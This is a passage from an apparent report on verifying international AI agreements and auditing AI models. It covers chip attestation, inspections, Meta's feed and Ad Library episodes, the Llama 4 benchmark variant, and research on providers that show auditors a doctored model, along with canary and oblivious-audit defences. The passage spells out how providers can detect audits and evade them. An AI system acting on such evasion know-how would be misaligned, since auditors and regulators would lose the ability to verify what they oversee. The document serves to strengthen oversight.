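A government that accepts attestation also has to trust the company that makes the chips. China would have to believe that Nvidia keeps no copies of its keys and revokes them only for good reason, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that protected areas on chips are fast but require trust in the vendor. Cankaya thinks rival governments are unlikely to trust vendors to resist foreign states, or even their own.

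Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attack. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access defeated the attestation of several widely used server processors. Attestation therefore needs to be combined with cameras and inspectors. It is still useful against changes made through software alone, which are easier than physical changes to make on thousands of chips at once.

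The table sets out what each side has to take on trust.

| Part of the scheme | What the verifier relies on | What the prover relies on |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection | Inspectors saw every room and cable | Inspectors did not carry off secrets |
| Traffic commitments | The hardware records everything that passes, and there is no other link | The hardware sends out only the codes |
| Attestation | The manufacturer protected the keys and the operator has not extracted any | The chip contains no backdoor |
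| Choice of records | The prover cannot influence the draw | The verifier cannot demand everything |
| Jointly controlled data centre | The machines run the agreed tests on the right data | The machines reveal only the result |

### X-rays at a missile factory

There is a Cold War precedent for equipment that two enemies both accept. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles and continued to make a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors stationed at the factory checked what left it, eventually with an X-ray scanner that showed enough to tell the two missiles apart.

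Harack and colleagues credit the treaty's success to a mechanism of this kind, and note that work on it began years before the signing. The work took years partly because the equipment had to let inspectors check what they needed to without exposing other secrets. The governments were still settling verification details in December 1989, two years after signing. For AI, Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from rival countries build the hardware together, or publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws.

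The comparison is more encouraging about the politics than the engineering. A missile is too large to leave a factory except by the gate, and the scanner had to check only one thing about a few objects. A device on a network link has to process enormous amounts of data, and it contains microchips that could hide something. Harack and colleagues hope to solve this problem by using older, simpler chips that inspectors can examine. Cankaya doubts that this will be enough, because arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

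Cankaya's alternative doesn't require either side to trust the other's electronics. A splitter made of fused glass fibres, which has no logic to tamper with, sends identical light to both sides. The prover recomputes the codes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the verifier's device sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway for a whole cluster based on the same principle. Both sides still have to inspect the glass and the cables, which is much easier than inspecting billions of transistors.

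The INF Treaty's monitoring ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, until it expired in December 2009. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Scanning everything that leaves one factory cannot detect missiles made elsewhere. Monitoring declared data centres has the same limit, so the data centre schemes depend on chip tracking to find undeclared sites.

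### When a chip stops replying

A verifier could request a signed reply from each chip every few seconds. An operator who took a chip away to modify it would leave a gap in the replies, but a broken chip would also cause one.

Suppose one chip in 6,000 develops a fault each day, an assumed but plausible rate for chips under heavy use. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then have about 17 faults a day, or 500 in a 30-day month. If the operator also removed three working chips a day and reported them as faulty, the monthly total would rise to 590. Chance alone would typically move the total by only about 22 in either direction, so the extra 90 should stand out.

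But this works only if the inspectors know the true fault rate, which varies with the chips' age, temperature and workload. They could easily miss one false report of a failed chip each day. After a year, the operator would have 365 working chips, slightly more than the 314 in Shavit's example of a training run that inspectors would want to catch.

A rule about broken chips would do more than better statistics. It could require the prover to keep every failed chip in the building until an inspector has checked its serial number and watched it leave. At seventeen failures a day, a small team could check a week's worth, about 120 chips, in one visit. A country with ten million chips would have nearly 1,700 failures a day and would need inspectors permanently on site.

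Other records can help distinguish real faults from invented ones. For example, a dead chip stops drawing power and sending data, and the job it was working on may have to restart. An operator could fake each of these signs, but would have to keep them consistent with one another.

Cankaya raises the same problem for failed checks of any kind. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier excuses every mismatch, the prover can pass off cheating as malfunction, but if it treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the content of those steps to politics. This is a major omission, since the dispute in Iran has been less about what inspectors saw than about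 what others are entitled to conclude from the inspectors' lack of access.

### Messages, incident reports and staff computers

A broken chip usually leaves a written record, because an engineer gets an alert, opens an incident report and orders a replacement. Harack and colleagues call the systems that carry this kind of information "institutional digital infrastructure", which includes internal messages, incident reports and the computers of important staff.

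The prover could show that a data centre's systems follow certain rules. For example, it might declare that a particular computer only sends messages of a certain kind at certain intervals, and let the verifier attach a simple device to confirm this. The prover could also give the verifier structured access to the systems as evidence for other claims. A verifier who doubted a reported fault could ask for the incident report, the parts order and the record of the technician's entry, or have software check that these records agree without revealing anything else.

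Such records mattered in the deception cases described earlier. Volkswagen's engineers discussed their software in documents that some of them later tried to delete, and American prosecutors rely on messages between the alleged server smugglers. In both cases, though, investigators had legal powers to obtain material the participants hoped to keep private. People who know that an inspector will read their incident reports will write them more guardedly.

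The larger weakness is that the prover may keep a second system. It could show inspectors a tidy incident database while staff discuss the real incidents on private phones. Harack and colleagues treat this as another case of proving that something is absent, and offer only a partial remedy. Because computers and cables are physical, a prover might show that a building has no other means of communication. That could work for a control room, but it would be very hard for a whole company or ministry, because staff can communicate elsewhere after they go home.

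Institutional records are therefore better for catching inconsistencies than for proving compliance. An operator who falsifies incident reports has to keep them consistent with door logs, power readings and parts orders for years, which takes effort and a growing number of people, any of whom might reveal the deception.

### Staff, access and random recomputation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes combining six layers of verification. One layer uses security features in the AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, with network taps in one and sensors such as power meters in the other. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance without the others.

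If the six layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the probability that at least one would expose it would be $1-0.5^6$, or about 98%. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a government that assigns only its most loyal staff to a secret project weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes foreign spying harder too.

A violation is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. Automation could make cheating easier to hide, since a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer potential informants. Harack and colleagues also doubt that evidence from staff can support a high-stakes agreement by itself, because a government can control whom inspectors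 meet.

These layers have the advantage of being available soon. Whistleblower programmes require no new technology, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that the chip and device layers will remain possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes most of the mechanisms it surveys as years of research away from use, and proposes physical access as a stopgap. For example, chips that reliably report their own location may take years to develop, but inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. Physical access demands more from the party being verified than from engineers, so the problem becomes political rather than technical.

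Harack and colleagues think the political problem is manageable. An inspector walking through a data centre sees its layout, machines and connections, which are mostly what the visit is meant to check. Missile inspectors worked at far more sensitive sites. This argument seems fair for a commercial data centre, especially if governments follow the advice to keep AI chips away from military equipment. It is less convincing for a country that has just seen Iran's declared nuclear sites bombed.

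Cankaya's system gives inspectors and insiders a smaller role and relies mainly on re-running random samples of the recorded work. The tests would run inside the prover's own data centre, so that no secrets would have to leave it, even in encrypted form. At least three separate groups of machines would run them, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and they would release a result only if all of them agreed. Fast chips that nobody trusts could do the heavy calculation, because they would not receive the prover's claimed answer and so could not simply repeat it.

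With 3,000 checks and no mismatches, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. Cankaya stresses that the number of checks does not depend on how much computing power the verifier monitors. That is correct for a percentage, but a treaty may need to catch a violation of a certain size. If every record covers the same amount of work, 0.1% of 100,000 chips is 100 chips, while 0.1% of ten million is 10,000, which could train a substantial model. To keep the limit at 100 chips, the number of checks must grow with the number of chips monitored, reaching about 300,000 for ten million chips. That is feasible if machines do the checking.

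The sampling also assumes that the taps capture all the relevant traffic and that re-running a false record always exposes it. Building inspections and the digital perimeter exist largely to keep those assumptions true. All three proposals therefore need someone in the building at some point, and they differ mainly in how often that person has to return.

### Prototypes in 2026

In the earlier example of a company with 30,000 chips, an invented limiter slowed the connections between chips to prevent large-scale training. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested this idea on real AI chips and found that bandwidth limits separate training from answering requests. In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that uses processors designed for network traffic to limit the connections of a whole tray of chips.

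Limiters reveal very little about what the prover is doing, which makes them attractive as a first step, but they are rather blunt. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so a limit that prevents training now may not prevent it for long. Inspectors would need the authority to tighten the limit, and the prover would need some assurance that they could not do so arbitrarily.

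Other parts are at an earlier stage. Amodo has run initial experiments on filling a machine's memory with random data to show that nothing else is stored there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration version of its gateway would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. This is very little compared with the cost of a data centre, but a demonstration version does not have to withstand attack by a government.

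Commercial demand may help with the narrower problem of proving which version of a model is running. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* concluded that this looks feasible with current methods and useful to customers. With such proof, an auditor could check that the model in use is the one that outside experts tested. Anthropic has publicly promised a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to that model. Companies have their own reasons to want this kind of verification, including protection against insiders who tamper with their models.

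These trials show that some of the components can work, but they do not test a complete system against a well-funded opponent who is free to study it. Cankaya hopes critics will find flaws in the design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory, and adds that a government could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment. The network filter that would strip hidden signals from the traffic does not yet exist in the form the system needs.

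### A few years, with serious effort

Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifying rules on data centre computing appears possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". In their summary, they rate such rules as unverifiable at present but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The estimate is reasonable for the traffic commitments, where much of the technology is familiar. It looks optimistic for the jointly controlled data centre, whose security problems have no known solution and whose location would also have to be negotiated.

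AMC Insights (2026), a policy brief published by Uppsala University, recommends creating a new inspectorate to run the verification system, modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The brief also advises against copying that organisation's seven-year limit on staff employment, which drives out experienced people. Losing them would be particularly damaging in a data centre scheme, because inspectors who don't know how an operator normally works will have trouble recognising an unusual change.

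Governments could start practising verification before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a test bed for broader agreements, since governments already need to check exported chips and would benefit immediately.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the countries that lead in AI will want verification to work. A leader has the most secrets to lose and the most progress to give up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that the United States might not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. But a country with a narrow lead may be racing mainly because it fears being overtaken, and could safely slow down if it could confirm that its rivals had too.

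Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss would be ten times the expected gain, a detection rate just above 10% is enough. But if a government believes that one secret training run would give it a decisive and lasting advantage, the gain may exceed any penalty that others could later impose, and even certain detection would not deter it. The verifier would have to catch the run while there was still time to stop it. Checking records months afterwards protects the prover's secrets better, but also gives the prover time to finish the run.

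Harack and colleagues suggest that countries could gradually move some of their chips to neutral territory, where a country that left the agreement would lose them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would apply more direct pressure by requiring countries to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify well enough. Inspectors or other approved means would continually confirm that the chips stay off, which is far easier than verifying chips in use. This rule would give the country with the most chips the strongest reason to pay for better verification, but also the strongest reason not to sign the agreement.

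## Audits of AI models whose provider can change the answers

Auditors of a commercial AI model rarely get into the data centre. They usually have roughly the same access as a customer, so they can send inputs and see only the outputs. Researchers call this a black-box audit. It is inexpensive, exposes few trade secrets and works on almost any model.

Because the provider computes the answers, it can send the auditor's questions to one model and the public's to another, or change the model after the audit. Volkswagen's cars had to detect an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, but an AI company may be notified of an audit in writing. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025), regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. A social media company could then use a lenient moderation model during the audit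 and restore the stricter one afterwards.

Several disputes over such tests have centred on Meta, and not all of them appear to involve deception.

### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, researchers gave a random group of consenting Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first, while the other participants kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Science, 2023) reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, a result that appeared to favor the algorithm.

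During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while these changes were probably in force. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

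It is hard to say how much this matters. If the measures cut the share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the ordinary algorithm would have been about 22% below the chronological feed instead of 41%. This estimate overstates the effect, because the drop began around 3 November and so covers at most 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two groups of researchers also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

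The measures changed over time. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. On 30 November, Facebook withdrew a measure aimed at posts containing keywords about voter fraud. It withdrew others in December and brought several back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Meta gave a congressional committee the full list with dates, but the public has never seen it.

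Meta told the editor of Science that it had been forthcoming about the measures. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The researchers stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different ranking system might change the result. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Science ran an editorial about the criticism but no correction. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

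Meta had an obvious reason to change the feed during a disputed election, and nothing here shows that it did so to influence the study. Whatever the motive, the change distorted the study's comparison, and readers of the study did not learn about it. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers had registered their plan in advance, while the platform had no duty to register anything. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, so a company in its position with worse intentions would have known exactly what to change and when.

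### Cleaning up what regulators search for

Meta's treatment of its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, was more deliberate. According to internal documents that Reuters described on 31 December 2025 (carried by Carrier Management, 2025), Japanese officials were angry about scam ads in 2024, and Meta realised that they were using keyword searches of the library as a simple test of Meta's performance.

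Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which carries the Reuters report at length, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, staff went four days without finding a fraudulent ad. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

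Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer overall. He added that user reports of scams had halved in the past year.

Stone is right that the deleted ads were gone, but regulators can use a library search to judge the rest of the platform only if the company does not choose its deletions by predicting what they will search for. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes only 5% of the scam ads but all of the ones the regulators would find. If Reuters has described the documents accurately, the company planned its deletions to do well on a test, although every search result was still true.

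Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers, which was harder to fake, and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that defying the rule would cost more than the company earned in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry credits stricter regulation with a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but Meta found in its own analysis that its systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead.

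### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (announcement reproduced in Willison, *Llama 4*). Meta let people download a different version.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta said it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site changed its rules and announced that it was adding the standard version. It also published more than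 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis (The Decoder, 2025).

The label makes it hard to call the difference between the two models a secret, but few people who saw the rating beside a download link would have guessed it. The innocent explanation became harder to believe in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was critical of Meta's AI operation generally, but he was in a good position to know.

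An auditor who gets odd answers usually cannot tell whether the provider planned to deceive them or made a routine update. Intent matters a great deal when deciding on a punishment but less when designing the audit, because requiring providers to report every significant change during the test would cover both cases. Honest providers could comply easily, and deceiving the auditor this way would mean breaking an explicit rule.

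### When the provider knows what the auditor expects

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study the deliberate version of the problem, in which a platform shows the auditor a different model from the one its users get. Their example of a rule is that a model must treat two groups equally. The model $h$ answers yes (1) or no (0), say to a loan application, and $A$ records which group the applicant belongs to. The unfairness of the model is the difference between the groups' approval rates:

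$$\mu(h) = P(h=1 \mid A=1) - P(h=1 \mid A=0)$$

The fair set, $F$, is the set of models with $\mu(h)=0$. The auditor also has some idea of how a genuine model for this task would answer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this the auditor's prior and define it as the set $H$ of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see. A model that approves bankrupt applicants and refuses millionaires would fall outside $H$.

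The auditor then checks whether the model it has been shown is in $F$, which would make it fair, and in $H$, which would make it look genuine. This test relies on two assumptions. The first is that the platform's real model is in $H$, so an honest platform is never accused of lying. The second is that at least one model is in both $F$ and $H$, since otherwise the auditor would know that the platform was unfair without asking it anything.

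A platform that knows $H$ can always pass both tests. It also knows $F$, because it knows what fairness means, and by assumption some model is in both sets. The platform picks such a model and shows the auditor that model's answers.

In a simple example, an auditor checks a platform's loan model on ten applicants, five from each of two groups. The auditor's file lists three people in the first group and two in the second who deserved a loan. The auditor accepts a model as genuine if its decisions differ from the file for at most two people. The platform's real model approves four people in the first group and one in the second, a gap of 60 percentage points in approval rates. It wrongly approves one applicant and wrongly refuses another, so it counts as genuine, but it fails on fairness because of the gap.

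If the platform has seen the file, it can copy the file's answers and approve one extra person in the second group. Each group then has three approvals, so the gap is zero, and the platform's answers differ from the file for only one person. The platform passes both tests while its customers keep getting the unfair model.

Without the file, the platform must start from its own answers, and it needs at least three changes to make the groups equal. Each change either corrects one of the model's two mistakes or adds a new one, so three changes leave one, three or five disagreements. The platform escapes only if it corrects both mistakes. If it chooses the changes at random, its chance of doing so is at most one in eight. A real platform would do better than random by changing the decisions in which its model had the lowest confidence.

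This is a problem for audits built on public benchmarks, because every provider can look up their contents. It also explains what went wrong for the Japanese regulators, whose searches had effectively become public.

### What a private dataset can catch

An auditor that keeps its data secret may detect that a platform has changed its answers, but the odds depend on the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the platform makes the fewest changes needed to equalise the groups, and calculate how often the resulting answers stray too far from the auditor's data. This depends on how unequal the auditor's own correct answers are between the groups ($\delta$) and how much error the auditor tolerates in a genuine model ($\tau$). Detection becomes more likely as $\delta$ gets closer to $\tau$.

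If $\delta$ is zero, the auditor never catches a platform that fakes equality. The correct answers then already give the groups equal approval rates, so faking equality moves the platform's answers towards the correct ones. The method therefore works best where accuracy and equal approval rates conflict.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated cheating with four standard techniques for making models fairer, because cheating and honest repair use the same calculation. The two differ only in whether the company applies the technique to everybody or just to the auditor. A company that had honestly repaired its model for all its users, making it somewhat less accurate, might therefore look like a cheat. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the real model always looks genuine, but regulators could not rely on that assumption.

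The experiments tested models that predicted whether people in Minnesota census records had a job, and models that predicted traits such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. Platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often the model's entire unfairness, though this sometimes raised the auditor's suspicions. As the number of audit questions rose from 100 to 5,000, the amount of unfairness a platform could hide without detection shrank towards zero for smiling. For every other task shown, a platform could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 questions.

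The difference comes from how hard the task is. Nearly every decent model can recognise a smile, so a few strange answers stand out. Even good models make many more mistakes when predicting employment, so a dishonest platform can hide its altered answers among them.

### Hiding the questions among others

Another approach lets the provider see a long list of questions without learning which ones count. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) first shows how easily a provider can manipulate an ordinary audit. If an auditor sends 400 questions, half about each group, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, the provider can pass by changing two answers.

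To catch this, the auditor includes a few questions whose answers it already has, perhaps from asking the public version of the model as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues call these questions canaries. The sampling formula from the chip example gives the chance of detection, with canaries in place of inspections, $f$ as the share of answers the provider changes, and $d$ as the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and $d=0.8$, the auditor has about a 2% chance of noticing.

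The new protocol works as follows.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.

2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the answers, so that it cannot alter them later.

3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in someone else's database without revealing which ones.

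4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and checks the canaries.

Godinot and colleagues tested this on data about credit-card defaults, American defendants' risk of reoffending (the COMPAS dataset) and hateful posts on Twitter. They trained models, measured each gap, and calculated how many answers a provider would have to change to hide half of it. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit. The table shows results for three of their seven settings, with 50 canaries.

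| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, new protocol | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, new protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because most of the doubling comes from a difference in assumptions. The figures for the ordinary audit assume that the provider removes only half the gap, while those for the new protocol assume that it removes the whole gap. Godinot and colleagues' formula gives a number of changes that is enough for a cautious provider to pass at least 80% of the time, which is not necessarily the minimum. In all seven settings, the safety margin it requires is larger than the permitted gap,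 so the provider is assumed to remove the gap entirely.

A bolder provider could remove half the gap under the new protocol too. For COMPAS, it would have to change about 78 of the 2,778 answers, the same share as 39 of 1,389, and the canaries would catch it no more often than before. But it would then fail the audit about half the time, because the result from the randomly drawn questions could fall above or below the limit. In an ordinary audit, the provider knows the questions and can be sure of passing.

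Under the protocol, then, a provider that changes its answers can no longer be sure of passing, and the rules around the audit determine whether trying is worth the risk. If a provider that fails can quietly ask for another audit, and has an even chance of passing each one, three attempts give it a seven-in-eight chance of passing at least once. But if failure means a fine or a published result, the provider may decide not to try even once.

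The audit requires modest computation. Once the provider has prepared the database, a retrieval takes about a millisecond if the database is 128 kibibytes, which has room for roughly a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds if it is eight gibibytes. The provider also has to run its model on the extra questions, which is trivial for a loan model but less so for a large language model that writes long answers.

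The assumptions are more demanding, because a regulator must be able to impose the protocol and the candidate questions must resemble what real users ask. The commitment does not establish which model the public gets. Only the canaries connect the audit to that model, and they work poorly when one group is small. For the hateful posts, where the smaller group made up about 8% of the data, 50 canaries would miss the manipulation 97% of the time.

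### One model for everybody, chosen with care

Canaries are useless against a company that gives the auditor and the public the same model but chose that model to suit itself. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much freedom such a company has. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, so a company in a dispute with one customer can look for an accurate model that rules against that customer.

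A provider could edit the numbers inside a finished model, which Chou and colleagues call hard manipulation. They prove that if a model is flexible enough, its owner can reverse nearly any single prediction without changing any of the other scored predictions. They tested this on four standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending. They could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one, and the models' overall error stayed within 1% of the original.

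In soft manipulation, the company trains many models by ordinary methods, varying the settings and data cleaning, then keeps the one it likes best and edits nothing. Chou and colleagues trained between about 2,400 and 2,800 models per dataset and kept those whose error was within 1% of the best model's. The share of people whose decision at least one of these models reversed ranged from 4.6% in the income data to 48.5% in a small German credit dataset. When the researchers also required good results on several other measures, including a fairness ratio, the shares fell to 3.4% and 35.0%.

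No single model reverses all those decisions at once, so these figures have little bearing on an audit of a whole population. They matter much more in a lawsuit over one person or event. Chou and colleagues also studied wildfires in California, where courts may one day use such models to decide how much damage to blame on carbon emissions. Their reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change. Equally accurate models, selected without any editing, gave estimates from −11% to 48%. The stricter checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, which would still let an oil company argue that climate change had hardly mattered.

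What an auditor can detect depends on what the company has to hand over.

| The auditor receives | Edited model | Hand-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the right to send its own questions | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| Also a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor who has the training data and code can detect an edited model by rebuilding the original and comparing the two. Rebuilding doesn't reveal that a model was hand-picked, because the disclosed code does produce that model, as the company says. The company doesn't disclose the other 2,000 models it tried. If it had to register beforehand which models it would try and how it would choose among them, the auditor could check that the chosen model followed from the plan.

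Registration takes little effort for a one-off analysis, and the United States already requires it for drug trials. But drug researchers register before their data exist, while a company facing a lawsuit usually has the data already. It could search privately for the model it wants and then register a plan that leads to that model. To prevent this, the company has to register its plan before the data exist or before the dispute begins, or somebody else has to run the search.

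Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of models in daily use, which change constantly. A customer who contests a refusal could then have the case judged by the version that made it. If the company also gave a regulator a commitment to each version on its release date, it could not alter the archived copy later.

### Is this the advertised model?

A customer or auditor may have a simpler worry, that the company is secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. People discovered the Llama 4 mismatch quickly because anyone could download the standard model and compare. Testers can make the same kind of comparison statistically by putting the same questions to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then checking whether the answers differ.

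Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one mismatch doesn't prove that the provider is dishonest. Suppose the genuine model answers yes to a question 60% of the time, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider and a 20% chance of missing a dishonest one. The table gives the approximate number of answers the tester would need.

| What the interface serves | Yes answers | Answers needed |
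|---|---|---|
| A quite different model | 50% | 150 |
| A slightly altered model | 58% | 3,700 |
| The quite different model, for one request in ten | 59% | 15,000 |

Detecting a substitution on a tenth of requests takes a hundred times as many answers as detecting a complete one, because the number needed grows with the square of the dilution. Using many different questions can reduce this number and makes the test harder for the provider to recognise. An auditor who tests twenty honest providers at these settings should expect to accuse one of them.

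A positive result shows that the answers differ but not why, just as the first road measurements of Volkswagen's diesels did not explain the high emissions. The provider may have added a safety filter, changed its hidden instructions to the model or updated its software. Exact recomputation, as in the data-centre proposals, would at least rule out randomness as an explanation. Cryptographic proofs would also establish which model ran.

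Most leading models are not available to download, so outsiders have no trusted copy to compare with the one the provider serves. They can only compare the interface's responses from one week to the next, or between an auditor's account and an ordinary customer's. These comparisons can reveal a change or a difference in treatment, but not that the provider has served everyone the wrong model from the start.

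### Permission to look

All of these methods need some access that the provider often prefers to refuse. Some social media companies have already cut researchers' access. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) tracks the research interfaces of X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to the end of 2024. X, then called Twitter, ended free access in February 2023, which stopped many projects midway. Its paid plans cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 for two million. Meta shut CrowdTangle, a popular tool for studying what spreads on its platforms, in August 2024, after opening a replacement with stricter conditions.

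Burnat and Davidson estimate that Reddit's programme approved about a third of applications. It limited researchers to 100 requests an hour. If an AI company imposed the same limit, the 15,000-answer test would take more than six days, and the model could change during that time. Reddit also required its staff to review papers before publication. None of the four companies gave researchers data on how much their algorithms had amplified particular posts.

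The companies often cite privacy, a fair concern after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Burnat and Davidson are unconvinced, because all four companies gave commercial partners much wider access over the same period. Privacy is also a weaker objection to audits of AI models, since an auditor can write its own questions and does not need to see anyone's personal data.

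An auditor first needs the right to use the public interface without identifying itself. Canaries and substitution tests both depend on this right, and a provider can defeat them by banning automated queries in its terms of service and closing accounts it suspects. The oblivious protocol works only if the provider is required to answer the full candidate list. To catch an edited model, the auditor must be able to demand code and training data, and to catch a hand-picked one, it needs a plan filed in time.

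Existing rules supply only part of this. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from insurance to DNA evidence. They used a language model to help find the documents, then read them closely themselves. Every field required some documentation. In most, a regulator or court could ask to test the model, and could often obtain its data or code. No field required companies to register their search for a model in advance.

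Contracts can fill some gaps, but a company that grants access can usually withdraw it. Jackson reports that the observer of the Facebook election project called the arrangement "independence by permission", and wants Congress to require access by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this by requiring large platforms to give approved researchers data on serious risks to society. Burnat and Davidson found that all four platforms they examined fell short of the Act's requirements in some respect at the end of 2024. In 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, and Godinot and colleagues cite the case as an example of a platform not providing the data it owed.

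## Cryptographic proofs about AI models

An auditor who wants to know which model is answering usually has to trust the provider or demand the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider keep the weights secret and still convince an outsider that a particular model gave a particular answer, or that the model meets some numerical standard. In 2026, researchers produced such proofs for a model with 401 billion parameters. These proofs are practically impossible to fake, but each establishes only one precise statement, and the rule a regulator wants to enforce usually covers more than that statement.

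### From commitment to proof

For a single answer, the procedure has five steps.

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights.

2. A customer sends a question. The provider runs the model and returns the answer.

3. The provider rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. Some functions are awkward to write this way, so the provider takes their values from a fixed table and proves that every value it used is in the table.

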